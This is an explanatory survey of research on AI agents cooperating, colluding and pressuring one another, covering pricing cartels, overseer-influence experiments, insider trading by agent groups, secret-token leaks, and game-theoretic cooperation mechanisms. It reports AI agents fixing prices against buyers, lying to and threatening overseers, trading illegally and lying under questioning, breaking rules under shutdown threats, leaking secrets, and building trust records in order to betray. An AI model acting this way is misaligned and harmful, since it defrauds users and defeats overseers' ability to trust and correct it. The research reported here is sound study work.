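Anthropic observed a larger coalition in a pricing game. Between three and eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10, resold it, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economic theory predicts that in a single round of such a game, sellers will undercut one another until hardly any profit remains. When the agents had a private channel, one of them proposed in the first round that they coordinate, arguing that a price war would destroy everyone's margin. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

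A price-fixing agreement is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players. If n sellers charge the same price, each gets 1/n of the total profit. A seller that slightly undercuts the others gets nearly all of the profit for one round, but nothing afterwards if a permanent price war follows. The agreement can then hold only if the sellers' discount factor, the weight they give to the next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least 1 − 1/n. That is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. A larger cartel should therefore be harder to hold together, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the larger groups colluded less.

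The agents also matched one another's prices to the penny when their only information was a public price list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical sellers in full competition would also charge identical prices. Whether the matching shows collusion therefore depends on how far prices stayed above 10, which Anthropic doesn't state. If they stayed well above it, banning private messages would not protect buyers, because each seller could see at once when another undercut it and retaliate in the next round.

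Each seller agent was pursuing the profit it had been told to seek, so its cooperation with the other sellers was not a defection from its owner. The cooperation came at the buyers' expense, but an owner who checked only whether the agent followed its instructions would find nothing wrong.

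## How other agents pressure an agent to abandon its instructions

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game could form a cartel without disobeying anyone. In other cases, one agent can give another a reason to drop its instructions by offering help, arguing, lying or threatening. The target weighs this against what its principal told it to do, then complies or refuses, and may or may not report the attempt. If it refuses without reporting, it has kept to its instructions, but its principal doesn't learn that somebody is testing the system.

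### Persuasion, deception and coercion

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of influence by how each changes the target's decision. *Persuasion* uses arguments, information or framings to make the target prefer the requested action, without lies or threats. *Deception* gives the target false beliefs. *Coercion* threatens or imposes penalties, so that the target complies to avoid them.

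Suppose an agent reviews code for its principal. Approving safe code is worth 1 point, approving unsafe code costs 4, and rejecting is worth 0. The reviewer thinks the code is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so approval is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 on average, and it rejects. The agent that wrote the code could change this decision in three ways:

| | What the author of the code does | What changes for the reviewer | Value of approving | Value of rejecting |
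|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Shows that the code will run only on a test machine | Unsafe code costs 0.5 instead of 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Deception | Invents a passed security test | The code seems 90% likely to be safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coercion | Threatens to cut off the reviewer's tools | Rejecting costs 3 | −1.5 | −3 |

The persuaded reviewer may be right to approve, since its principal might well agree after seeing the same facts. The deceived reviewer is still trying to follow its instructions, much like an agent whose inputs an attacker controls. Only the coerced reviewer defects in the strict sense, because it knowingly puts its own interests ahead of its principal's.

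Agents can combine the three, for example by threatening something they have no power to do. A genuine trade, such as offering the answer to a hard task in return for a password, does not clearly fit any of the three.

### Requests that an overseer should reject

In three of the five environments that Smith and colleagues built, one agent asked an overseer agent to approve something that the overseer's written guidelines gave it grounds to reject. The items to approve were a proposal subject to data protection rules, code with a security flaw, and a report on impulsivity in dogs that had to follow the study's registered plan. The overseer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B or GPT-5.4 mini. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, made the requests and were instructed to use one particular form of influence. In a fourth environment, two personal assistants negotiated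 a meeting time for their users.

| | Rise in approvals by overseers (percentage points) | Negotiations won outright by the influencer | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 31.2 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Assistants that had instructions to negotiate fairly got their preferred time in only 2.7% of negotiations. Persuasion and coercion won far more often than that, but their gains were largely cancelled by failed negotiations, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the influencer then turned down. (Coercive assistants also had fewer turns in which to reach a deal.)

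The first column probably overstates the effect of influence. An ordinary run ended at the overseer's first decision, while an influencer could try again after a rejection, sending up to four messages. If an overseer approved 5% of requests at random each time, four attempts would get 19% approved, a rise of 14 points without any influence. Repeated attempts alone could account for much of the persuasion result and perhaps all of the coercion result. They can't explain why deception did better than the other two, because all three had the same number of chances.

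Influencers instructed to deceive sometimes won approval without making a claim that the documents contradicted. In the data protection review, overseers approved 48% of requests that included such a claim and 16% of those that did not. In the code review, they approved 48% and 44%, respectively. Most of the code approvals without such a claim rested partly on statements about how the company would deploy the code, such as which traffic would reach it. The influencers could not have known these details, but the overseers repeated them as fact. Smith and colleagues did not count these statements as false claims because the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them.

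Agents instructed to persuade often lied, even though their prompt forbade fabrication. Their conversations with overseers contained a false claim 57% of the time, compared with 3.5% for ordinary conversations. When Smith and colleagues kept only the conversations that followed the rules, approvals still rose by about the same amount, 17.7 points, so honest argument seems to work too.

The fifth environment tested only persuasion, between two research agents that shared a forum. One agent secretly aimed to steer the other's safety research in an unproductive direction. Its persuasion raised the share of targets that changed direction by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade a copy of itself. GPT-5.4 had little or no effect as the persuader. A principal would have trouble noticing such a failure, because the target breaks no rule and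 keeps doing research.

### Why threats achieved so little

The experimenters made coercion possible by giving influencers tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or expose a named person to harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 threatened the overseer in nearly every conversation. The two Claude models almost never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the task in 95% of its runs. That refusal is the main reason the average effect was a rise of only 5.7 points. The rise was 15 points in conversations where the influencer attempted coercion and followed its other instructions, though Smith and colleagues think this figure is too high.

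Agents that threatened overseers more often did not get more approvals. Overseers approved 18% of requests from Claude Opus 4.6, which hardly ever threatened them, and 18%, 13% and 12% of those from Kimi, Gemini and Grok. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time and usually said it had no bearing on their assessment. They never gave the threat as a reason when they approved a request.

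The approving overseers may simply have found the arguments good enough. Smith and colleagues also suggest that arguments could give an overseer a face-saving way to yield, as they do for governments. The stated reasons aren't enough to determine whether an overseer was persuaded or gave in to a threat, because it could cite an argument in either case. The overseers also had little to lose in a test, and an agent that faced permanent replacement might behave differently. The researchers consider it unrealistic that a high-stakes system would give an agent such power over its own overseer.

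### Groups that break the law together

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that managed a firm's investments and received a tip about a secret merger. They could not legally use the tip. The agents decided whether to trade, reported their reasons to a manager, and answered her when she asked directly about the trade. No prompt told them to influence anyone or to lie. Either one agent did all this alone, or three divided the work, with Maya collecting information, Noah recommending a strategy, and Elena deciding whether to trade and reporting to the manager.

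The study tested seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The four system prompts were ethical, neutral, profit-maximising and ruthless. Five conditions added pressure through an existential threat, a high or low risk of detection, or a strong or weak earlier refusal. Each combination ran 100 times, and another language model judged the results. The table gives percentages of all runs.

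| | Single agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded and kept lying under questioning | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| Traded on the tip, existential pressure | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| Traded and kept lying, existential pressure | 36% | 87% |

Groups lied more mainly because they traded on the tip more often. Once an agent had done so, it nearly always concealed this and kept up the lie, whether it worked alone or in a group. If groups had traded on the tip as rarely as single agents, their rate of persistent lying would have been about 32%, almost the same as for single agents.

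Part of the difference in trading could come from having more agents who might suggest it. Suppose each of three agents is as likely to favour the trade as a lone agent is to make it, and one advocate is enough to carry the group. The group would then trade in

1 − (1 − 0.354)³ ≈ 73%

of runs, slightly above the actual 68%. This is only a rough comparison, since the models differed, but it means that the overall result does not require any agent to become less scrupulous in company. Under existential pressure the same calculation gives 80%, well below the actual 96%, so something else must have contributed there.

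The division of labour is one possible explanation. Maya's role was to pass on both public and private signals, so the tip reached Noah as part of a colleague's normal work. Elena then received a recommendation that already took it into account. Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly when the three agents could discuss the decision freely. Its rate of persistent lying under existential pressure was 78%, compared with 85% in the one-way chain. The agents therefore didn't need back-and-forth argument to keep lying, at least with this small model.

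Under existential pressure, groups given the ethical prompt still lied in 80% of runs, 71 points more than single agents, which implies a rate of about 9% for agents working alone. The ethical instruction thus restrained single agents but had little effect on groups. With the ruthless prompt, the gap was only 19 points, mostly because single agents lied far more often than they did with the ethical prompt.

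Onyame and colleagues attribute the effect of existential pressure to self-preservation strong enough to override the instructions. But they also describe a threat to the organisation, so an agent that breaks the law to keep the organisation in business may be putting the organisation's survival ahead of its rules rather than protecting itself. Threatening the organisation in some runs and the agents in others would separate the two motives.

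### A secret in exchange for help

TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reports an experiment in which researchers at the firm AE Studio told coding agents to repair a pricing service and keep a token secret. A forum of other agents had the solution, but to join it, an agent had to hand over the token and run an untrusted script. Agents gave up the token in 15% of runs with this group pressure, compared with 2% on ordinary forums.

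The researchers also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that a different agent would replace them if they failed. Of the agents given this threat, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those without it. The threat made finishing the task more valuable, which made the forum's help more valuable too. It wasn't coercion by a peer, because it didn't come from the forum.

Another agent may offer to help an agent with its task if it breaks a rule. In a simple model, the agent complies when Δp × v > c, where Δp is the increase in its chance of success, v is the value it places on success and c is the value it places on keeping the rule. With Δp = 0.8 and c = 5, an agent that values success at 5 refuses, because 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is less than 5. If the threat of replacement raises v to 8, the left side is 6.4 and the agent complies. A principal that puts an agent under heavy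 pressure to succeed can therefore make it easier for outside agents to recruit it, even if the agent only wants to finish its work.

Few of the agents that gave up the token told their users unprompted, but all admitted it when asked directly, whereas the insider traders kept lying under questioning. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request from the forum in 50 trials, while much of the leaked material came from two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. TechRadar links the leaks to low price, but the models also differ in developer and training, so price may have nothing to do with it.

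### Loyalty to peers and loyalty to principals

An agent can be called loyal to its peers if it acts to help them, whatever causes the behaviour. Its principal usually wants this, since a team works poorly when its members ignore one another's requests. Loyalty to peers conflicts with loyalty to the principal when the peers work for somebody else or have abandoned their own instructions. Mythos 5 agents faced the first kind of conflict on Anthropic's server, where their truces left some users' tasks undone.

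The Hugging Face attack is a more serious case of the second. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. That goes further than an earlier incident described in Import AI (2026), in which OpenAI agents shared answers on an obscure German wiki to cheat on their tasks, because those agents stood to gain from the exchange themselves.

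An agent can also fail its peers by obeying its instructions. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) had language models play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies. They told one player to care only about its own survival. When this player was the village's doctor, who can protect one person each night, it protected itself 24–70% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 6–15% under normal instructions. The village won less often in most cases, although few of the drops were statistically significant, and the player's public statements gave little sign of the change. Because the doctor was already following its instructions, more loyalty to them would not have helped the village.

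Agreeableness is one of several reasons the sources suggest for why an agent might side with its peers. In Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian news report on the attack, Peta Masters of King's College London says that training models to please their users can conflict with accuracy. If models also tried to please other agents, that would explain why a request from an unfamiliar agent sometimes works. But a generally agreeable overseer should also have given in to threats, and the overseers in Smith and colleagues' tests mostly resisted them.

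Masters also suggests that models learn deception from the human writing they train on. This fits the insider-trading agents, whose excuses about lucky timing and market analysis sound like those of human insider traders. Onyame and colleagues found that further training on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, cut persistent lying in groups from 62% to 30%. Training can therefore change the behaviour a lot, but this doesn't show that human writing caused it. Learned deception also doesn't explain why an agent would help a peer.

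The third explanation is that developers reward agents for succeeding as a group. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, OpenAI was training a model in May 2026 to collaborate with other agents and to be highly persistent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a drive to help other agents, learned from training as a subordinate agent, might outweigh the drive to behave as intended. A misaligned agent could then get help just by asking, without persuading, deceiving or threatening anyone.

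Persistence could produce some of the same behaviour without any such drive, since an agent determined to finish its task will accept help from anyone. METR's finding counts against persistence as the whole explanation, because an agent that cared only about its own task would not usually risk that task to help others, though it might if it expected help in return. The best test would be to train one copy of a model on team tasks and another on equally hard solo tasks. A stranger would then ask each copy for help that its instructions forbid, with no prospect of help in return.

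## Which arrangements keep or restore cooperation

An agent that resists pressure from its peers still has no reason to cooperate with a rival if it gains more by defecting. Repeated interaction can give it a reason if another round is likely and the agents forgive about the right share of defections. Contracts, mediators, reputation, readable code and the freedom to leave can also do this, and some of them work even if two agents meet only once.

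### Contracts

Suppose two agents in the standard prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 2.5 points. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, since the two payments cancel out when both defect. Cooperating now gives A more whatever B does, so A doesn't need to trust B or expect to meet it again. Any payment above 2 has this effect, because 2 is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator. Both agents also have a reason to sign, since each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

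The contract needs someone who can identify defectors and make them pay. Because defecting gains an agent 2, a payment of 2.5 deters it only if defectors pay more than 80% of the time. Charging cooperators by mistake also weakens the deterrent, because cooperating no longer guarantees that an agent avoids the payment. If the enforcer charges 85% of defectors and 10% of cooperators, defecting raises the expected payment by only 0.75 × 2.5 = 1.875, which is less than the gain of 2. A larger payment would make up for this, but it would also give agents more to gain from a false accusation.

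### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that chooses an agent's action if the agent delegates to it. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents, A and B, if both delegate, and will defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by defecting on its own. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, so A gets the same as if it had defected itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent also delegates.

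A mediator doesn't require anyone to collect fines, but it must control the agents' actions, and the agents must believe it will follow its rule. That rule must not have the mediator cooperate on behalf of a lone delegator, because B could then decline to delegate, defect and get a payoff of 5.

### Reputation

If agents change partners every round, the victim of a defection may never be able to retaliate, but reputation lets later partners punish the defector instead. In one version, every agent starts with a good label and loses it by defecting against an agent that has one. Agents cooperate with partners labeled good and defect against the rest. If every later partner knows the label, a defector loses as much as it would under permanent retaliation, so cooperation requires the same minimum discount factor of 0.5.

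To apply this rule, agents need more than a list of each other's past actions. If B defected last round, A also needs to know whether B's partner was in good standing, because B may only have been punishing a defector. The partner's standing depends on what it had done earlier, and to whom. Without this information, agents that punish defectors would ruin their own reputations.

### How language models used them

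Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts, mediation, reputation and repetition in four games:

- *Prisoner's dilemma*: mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- *Public goods game*: three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.
- *Traveller's dilemma*: two sellers name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the lower seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
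- *Trust game*: one player decides whether to invest in the other's business, while the other decides whether to share the returns.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were prompted to maximise their own points, and they made more than 50,000 decisions. For contracts and mediation, each model proposed a design and the players voted on the proposals. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it. In the repetition and reputation games, players were told there was an 80% chance of another round, and they saw what had happened in the last three rounds.

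Tewolde and colleagues prove that each arrangement can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if future rounds matter enough. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the theory does not predict what the models will do. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the paper's average payoffs.

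| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, own history only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition with the same partners | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
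| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores equal the share of cooperative choices, with later rounds counting for less. The trust game scores are less informative because they only measure how often the first player invested. An investment raises the players' total payoff from 8 to 20 whether or not the second player shares the returns, so a game in which the investor lost everything still gets the full score.

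Without any arrangement, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Contracts did best on average, partly because the choice became simple once everyone had signed. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even though delegating would have benefited them. In the public goods game, the models were also better at designing contracts than at designing mediators, and 94% of the contracts they proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection for every player, whatever the others did.

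A group can score well on average while one member does badly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, so it may not be typical. But payments between players only redistribute points, and a model that signs a careless contract can lose more through them than it gains from cooperation.

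### Why reputation did so badly

Cooperation fell sharply when partners varied, even though the models could see how each new partner had behaved. The models punished defection, defecting 80–100% of the time against agents that had defected in the previous round. But they did not reward cooperation, and cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of cases and did not mention reciprocity. Several models also defected in the first round, which gave them bad records from the start.

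Tewolde and colleagues suggest that information about partners' earlier partners does more harm than good, but the evidence is mixed. They ran the prisoner's dilemma in five settings with different history lengths and chances of another round. Adding this information increased cooperation in two settings and reduced it in three. Cooperation under reputation also tended to rise when another round became less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

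Changing partners reduces cooperation in some models but not others. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. The largest drop among the language models was Gemma's, from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. A model that cooperates with everyone doesn't need a reputation system to keep it cooperating, but an exploiter would do very well against it.

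Reputation also did much better when the players' problem was trusting each other rather than resisting the temptation to defect. Tewolde and colleagues ran a stag hunt for comparison, in which a successful hunt gave each player 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 points without any arrangement, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with reputation based on each partner's own history. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did poorly with contracts, possibly because the negotiations complicated a game in which players needed only reassurance.

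The researchers then simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn most. Without any arrangement, the score fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%. The improvement came from replacing models that earned less, not from any model learning to cooperate. The method could not handle reputation, so it is unclear whether switching models would have improved the score under that arrangement.

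### The freedom to leave

Leaving a partner is a mild form of retaliation. The victim of a defection loses one round and goes elsewhere, which also avoids a feud. But leaving only deters defectors if they have trouble finding new victims. If a defector can exploit a new partner in every round, it gets 5 a round, compared with 3 for cooperating. If finding each new partner takes one round with no payoff, it averages 2.5, so a patient agent does better by cooperating with the partner it has.

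In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), agents could end a match after any round. Six copies of one small model played in each tournament, and each agent had too few total rounds to play every match to full length. In one condition, the agents played for themselves. In the others, they formed two teams of three and played either only members of the other team or everyone. The table shows how often they cooperated.

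| | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 Reasoning | Cogito 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teams | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Teams, matches only against rivals | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Teams, matches against everyone | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Agents could leave in all three conditions, so the study cannot show how this option affected cooperation. The option alone was not enough to make these models cooperate reliably, since Qwen and Phi cooperated in only about a fifth of their choices when they played for themselves. They were prompted to seek "the highest personal score", which may have encouraged them to compete.

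Tonini and Galke conclude that competition between groups strengthens cooperation when agents also interact repeatedly. A simpler explanation is that agents in teams were instructed to maximise their team's score, which makes cooperating with a teammate always the better choice. In a match between teammates, mutual cooperation adds 6 points to the team's score, one-sided defection adds 5 and mutual defection adds 2. Tonini and Galke also found that matches between teammates accounted for most of the increase in cooperation.

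### Programs that read each other

Agents could also show each other how they will decide. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program can read the other as text before it acts. In a single prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

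The programs match, so both players get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. Tennenholtz proves that a version of this program can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Sustaining such outcomes normally requires repeated play.

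*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) points out that this equilibrium is fragile because the programs have to be exact copies. A different variable name or an extra space makes both defect, even if the programs would otherwise behave identically. If two developers each choose at random among ten equally good wordings, their programs will match one time in ten. Updating one program would also end the cooperation.

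*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. These programs can cooperate even if their code differs, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them. But proving what an arbitrary program will do is hard in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) therefore uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' strategies.

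Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can read such programs. Each model read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models made more mistakes with strategies that involve chance. The test would not detect a program that waits until round 11 to defect.

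The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, each agent saw its opponent's code and could rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints (code written to mislead the reader), but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

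It isn't clear how much readable code contributed to this. The programs inspected each other most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat, which uses only the history of play. In a simulation where more successful types spread, the prisoner's dilemma had stable populations of both kinds, all-cooperative and all-deceptive, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, pure payoff maximisers took over.

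### Which arrangements survive a conflict

None of these experiments included an agent whose goal was to harm the others, or to finish ahead of them even if that lowered its own score. Making a defector pay its victim 2.1 points is enough to deter an agent that maximizes only its own total, but the defector still finishes ahead, with 2.9 points to the victim's 2.1. The payment has to exceed 2.5 points before the defector finishes behind its victim.

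The payment must be even larger when cooperating alone is dangerous. Suppose an agent that cooperates alone loses 10 points because it has left itself undefended. The payment must then exceed 11 to make cooperation better whatever the other agent does. A payment between 2 and 11 turns the game into a stag hunt, where an agent no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator but may still defect for fear of cooperating alone.

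Enemies also have no obvious court to enforce the contract. Each could deposit its payment with a third party before acting, so that nobody has to collect from a hostile agent later. Both would still have to trust whoever holds the deposits and judges what happened.

Agents must trust a mediator even more, because it controls their actions. Suppose that with probability m it secretly favours B, defecting for B while cooperating for A. If B delegates, A expects 3(1 − m) points from delegating and 1 from defecting on its own, so it can accept a mediator that is up to 67% likely to be biased. If A instead loses 10 points when exploited, it should delegate only if 3(1 − m) − 10m ≥ 1, which lowers the limit to about 15%. Enemies are therefore likely to reject a mediator that ordinary trading partners would accept.

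Reputation depends on lasting identities. An agent that defects under a new name every round gets 5 points, minus any points deducted for the new name, while an honest agent gets 3. Reputation deters it only if the deduction is more than 2 points. Agents could refuse to trust newcomers, but that would also shut out honest ones. An attacker could also create several identities that cooperate with one another to build up good records.

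The table sets out what each arrangement relies on and what a conflict would probably do to it.

| Arrangement | What it relies on | Likely effect of a conflict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A good chance of another round | It needs no enforcer, but fails if either side expects to be destroyed | Theory; Tewolde and colleagues note that it needs no commitments |
| Contract | Someone who can judge both sides and make them pay | It fails without a common authority or deposits made in advance | Inference |
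| Mediator | A third party that both sides trust with their actions | Even a small risk of bias may lead one side to refuse | Inference |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and accurate records | Defectors change names or blame others | Inference, though agents in Anthropic's server experiment did disguise attacks as another agent's work |
| Freedom to leave | Another partner and a safe way out | It fails if enemies share a server or a border | Inference |
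| Readable code | Proof that the program on display is the one that runs | An enemy shows a harmless program and runs another | Inference; Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner warn that they assumed perfect transparency |

Contracts and mediators have an advantage after a conflict has started because they don't depend on past behaviour. Two agents that have betrayed each other many times still do better by cooperating once an enforceable contract is in place. Permanent retaliation, or a reputation rule that never clears a bad label, would rule out cooperation between them for good. The truces on Anthropic's server show that agents can also stop fighting without an enforcer.

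## How much one AI agent should trust another

Even with a contract, a mediator or a reputation system, an agent has to trust somebody. Trust here means an estimate of how likely another agent is to cooperate. An agent should cooperate only if this estimate reaches the trust threshold. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) similarly defines trust as the probability that an agent will perform an expected action.

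### Higher stakes require more trust

In the two-player stag hunt, which pays 10 for a successful hunt and 3 for hare, the threshold is only 0.3 because a betrayed hunter merely goes hungry. Suppose that betrayal costs 50 points instead, perhaps because hunting together means giving the partner access to a server. If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, hunting stag is worthwhile when

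10q − 50(1 − q) ≥ 3, or q ≥ 53/60 ≈ 0.88.

If an agent loses L points when its partner betrays it, the threshold for the partner's probability of cooperating is (3 + L)/(10 + L). A partner that cooperates 80% of the time is reliable enough for the ordinary hunt, but not for the one where betrayal loses the agent 50 points.

### Estimating trust from a record

The *beta reputation system*, which *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) credits to Jøsang and Ismail, turns a partner's record into a probability:

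trust = (honest acts + 1) / (all acts + 2).

The extra numbers work like one imaginary honest act and one imaginary betrayal, so a stranger scores 0.5 and a short record isn't treated as proof.

| Partner's record | Estimate | Enough when betrayal costs 50? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | No |
| 7 honest acts | 0.89 | Yes |
| 18 honest acts | 0.95 | Yes |
| 18 honest acts, 1 betrayal | 0.90 | Yes |
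| 18 honest acts, 2 betrayals | 0.86 | No |
| 18 honest acts, 1 betrayal counted five times | 0.76 | No |

A deceiver can therefore gain a partner's trust by cooperating seven times. If it cooperates eighteen times, it can then betray the partner twice before the estimate of its trustworthiness falls too low, and the partner loses 100 points as a result.

The formula works well for a partner that fails at random. Hunting with a partner that cooperates 90% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, more than the 3 points for hare, so it makes sense to continue after one failure. But the formula assumes each act is independent and equally likely to be honest, while a deceiver chooses when to betray. It can cooperate when little is at stake to build a good record, then defect when 50 points are at stake. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent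 systems*, call this *last-mile betrayal*. An agent could ignore evidence from low-stakes hunts, but then a stranger would have no way to qualify for high-stakes ones.

### The price of heavier penalties

Some systems punish betrayal more heavily. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) makes a seller's reputation fall twice as fast as it rises. If the beta formula counts each betrayal five times, a single betrayal ends the relationship with a partner that has 18 honest acts. A deceiver with 45 honest acts would still stay just above the threshold.

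Heavy penalties can make an agent reject honest partners when errors are common. Suppose an honest partner fails 5% of the time because of bugs or lost messages. Hunting with it earns 7 points a round on average. The ordinary formula eventually gives this partner a score of 0.95, but if each failure counts five times, its score settles at 0.95/(0.95 + 5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.79. The agent then rejects it and loses 4 points a round. With the fivefold penalty, an honest partner can fail at most 2.6% of the time and still be accepted, compared with 11.7% under the ordinary formula.

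Another option is to give evidence less weight as it ages, as *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) does with forgetting factors. If past acts lose a tenth of their weight each round, even an endless clean record counts as only ten acts, and one betrayal cuts the estimate from 0.92 to 0.83. This limits how much trust a patient deceiver can build up. But the honest partner that fails 5% of the time would be below the threshold in at least 37% of rounds.

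### What language models do with a record

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how often agents paid to check a teammate's work. Four agents in an escape-room game each held the answer to one puzzle, and the team escaped if one of them submitted all four answers correctly. Each agent had four coins, and checking another agent's puzzle cost one. A wrong submission killed the agent that made it, and if nobody submitted anything, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three agents used the model under test, and the fourth was a script.

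| Model | Checks per game without memory of earlier games | Checks per game with a teammate that was always right | Survival when the teammate sometimes failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 43.8% |

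Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking teammates that had never been wrong, and it scored worst in every condition. When the teammate sometimes failed, 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody submitted an answer. This shows that constant checking can be fatal when time is short, but not that checking less is safer in general, because the game penalized hesitation severely.

The models also didn't count failures the way the formula does. When the scripted teammate failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 later aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate. When the failures came in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%, about what equal checking of everyone would produce. The beta formula gives both records the same score, and a formula that gives older evidence less weight would lower the score more for the later failure. Chen suggests that two failures in a row are easier to remember as a story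 about an unreliable partner. Each condition had only five to ten runs, so small differences between models mean little.

Agents can also identify an untrustworthy partner but fail to use that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate twenty projects in a row. A deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. In one version, the agents reported their partners' good and bad acts after each game, and a beta formula converted these reports into scores. In the main setting, honest agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast ranked the saboteur last in about 90–95% of assessments.

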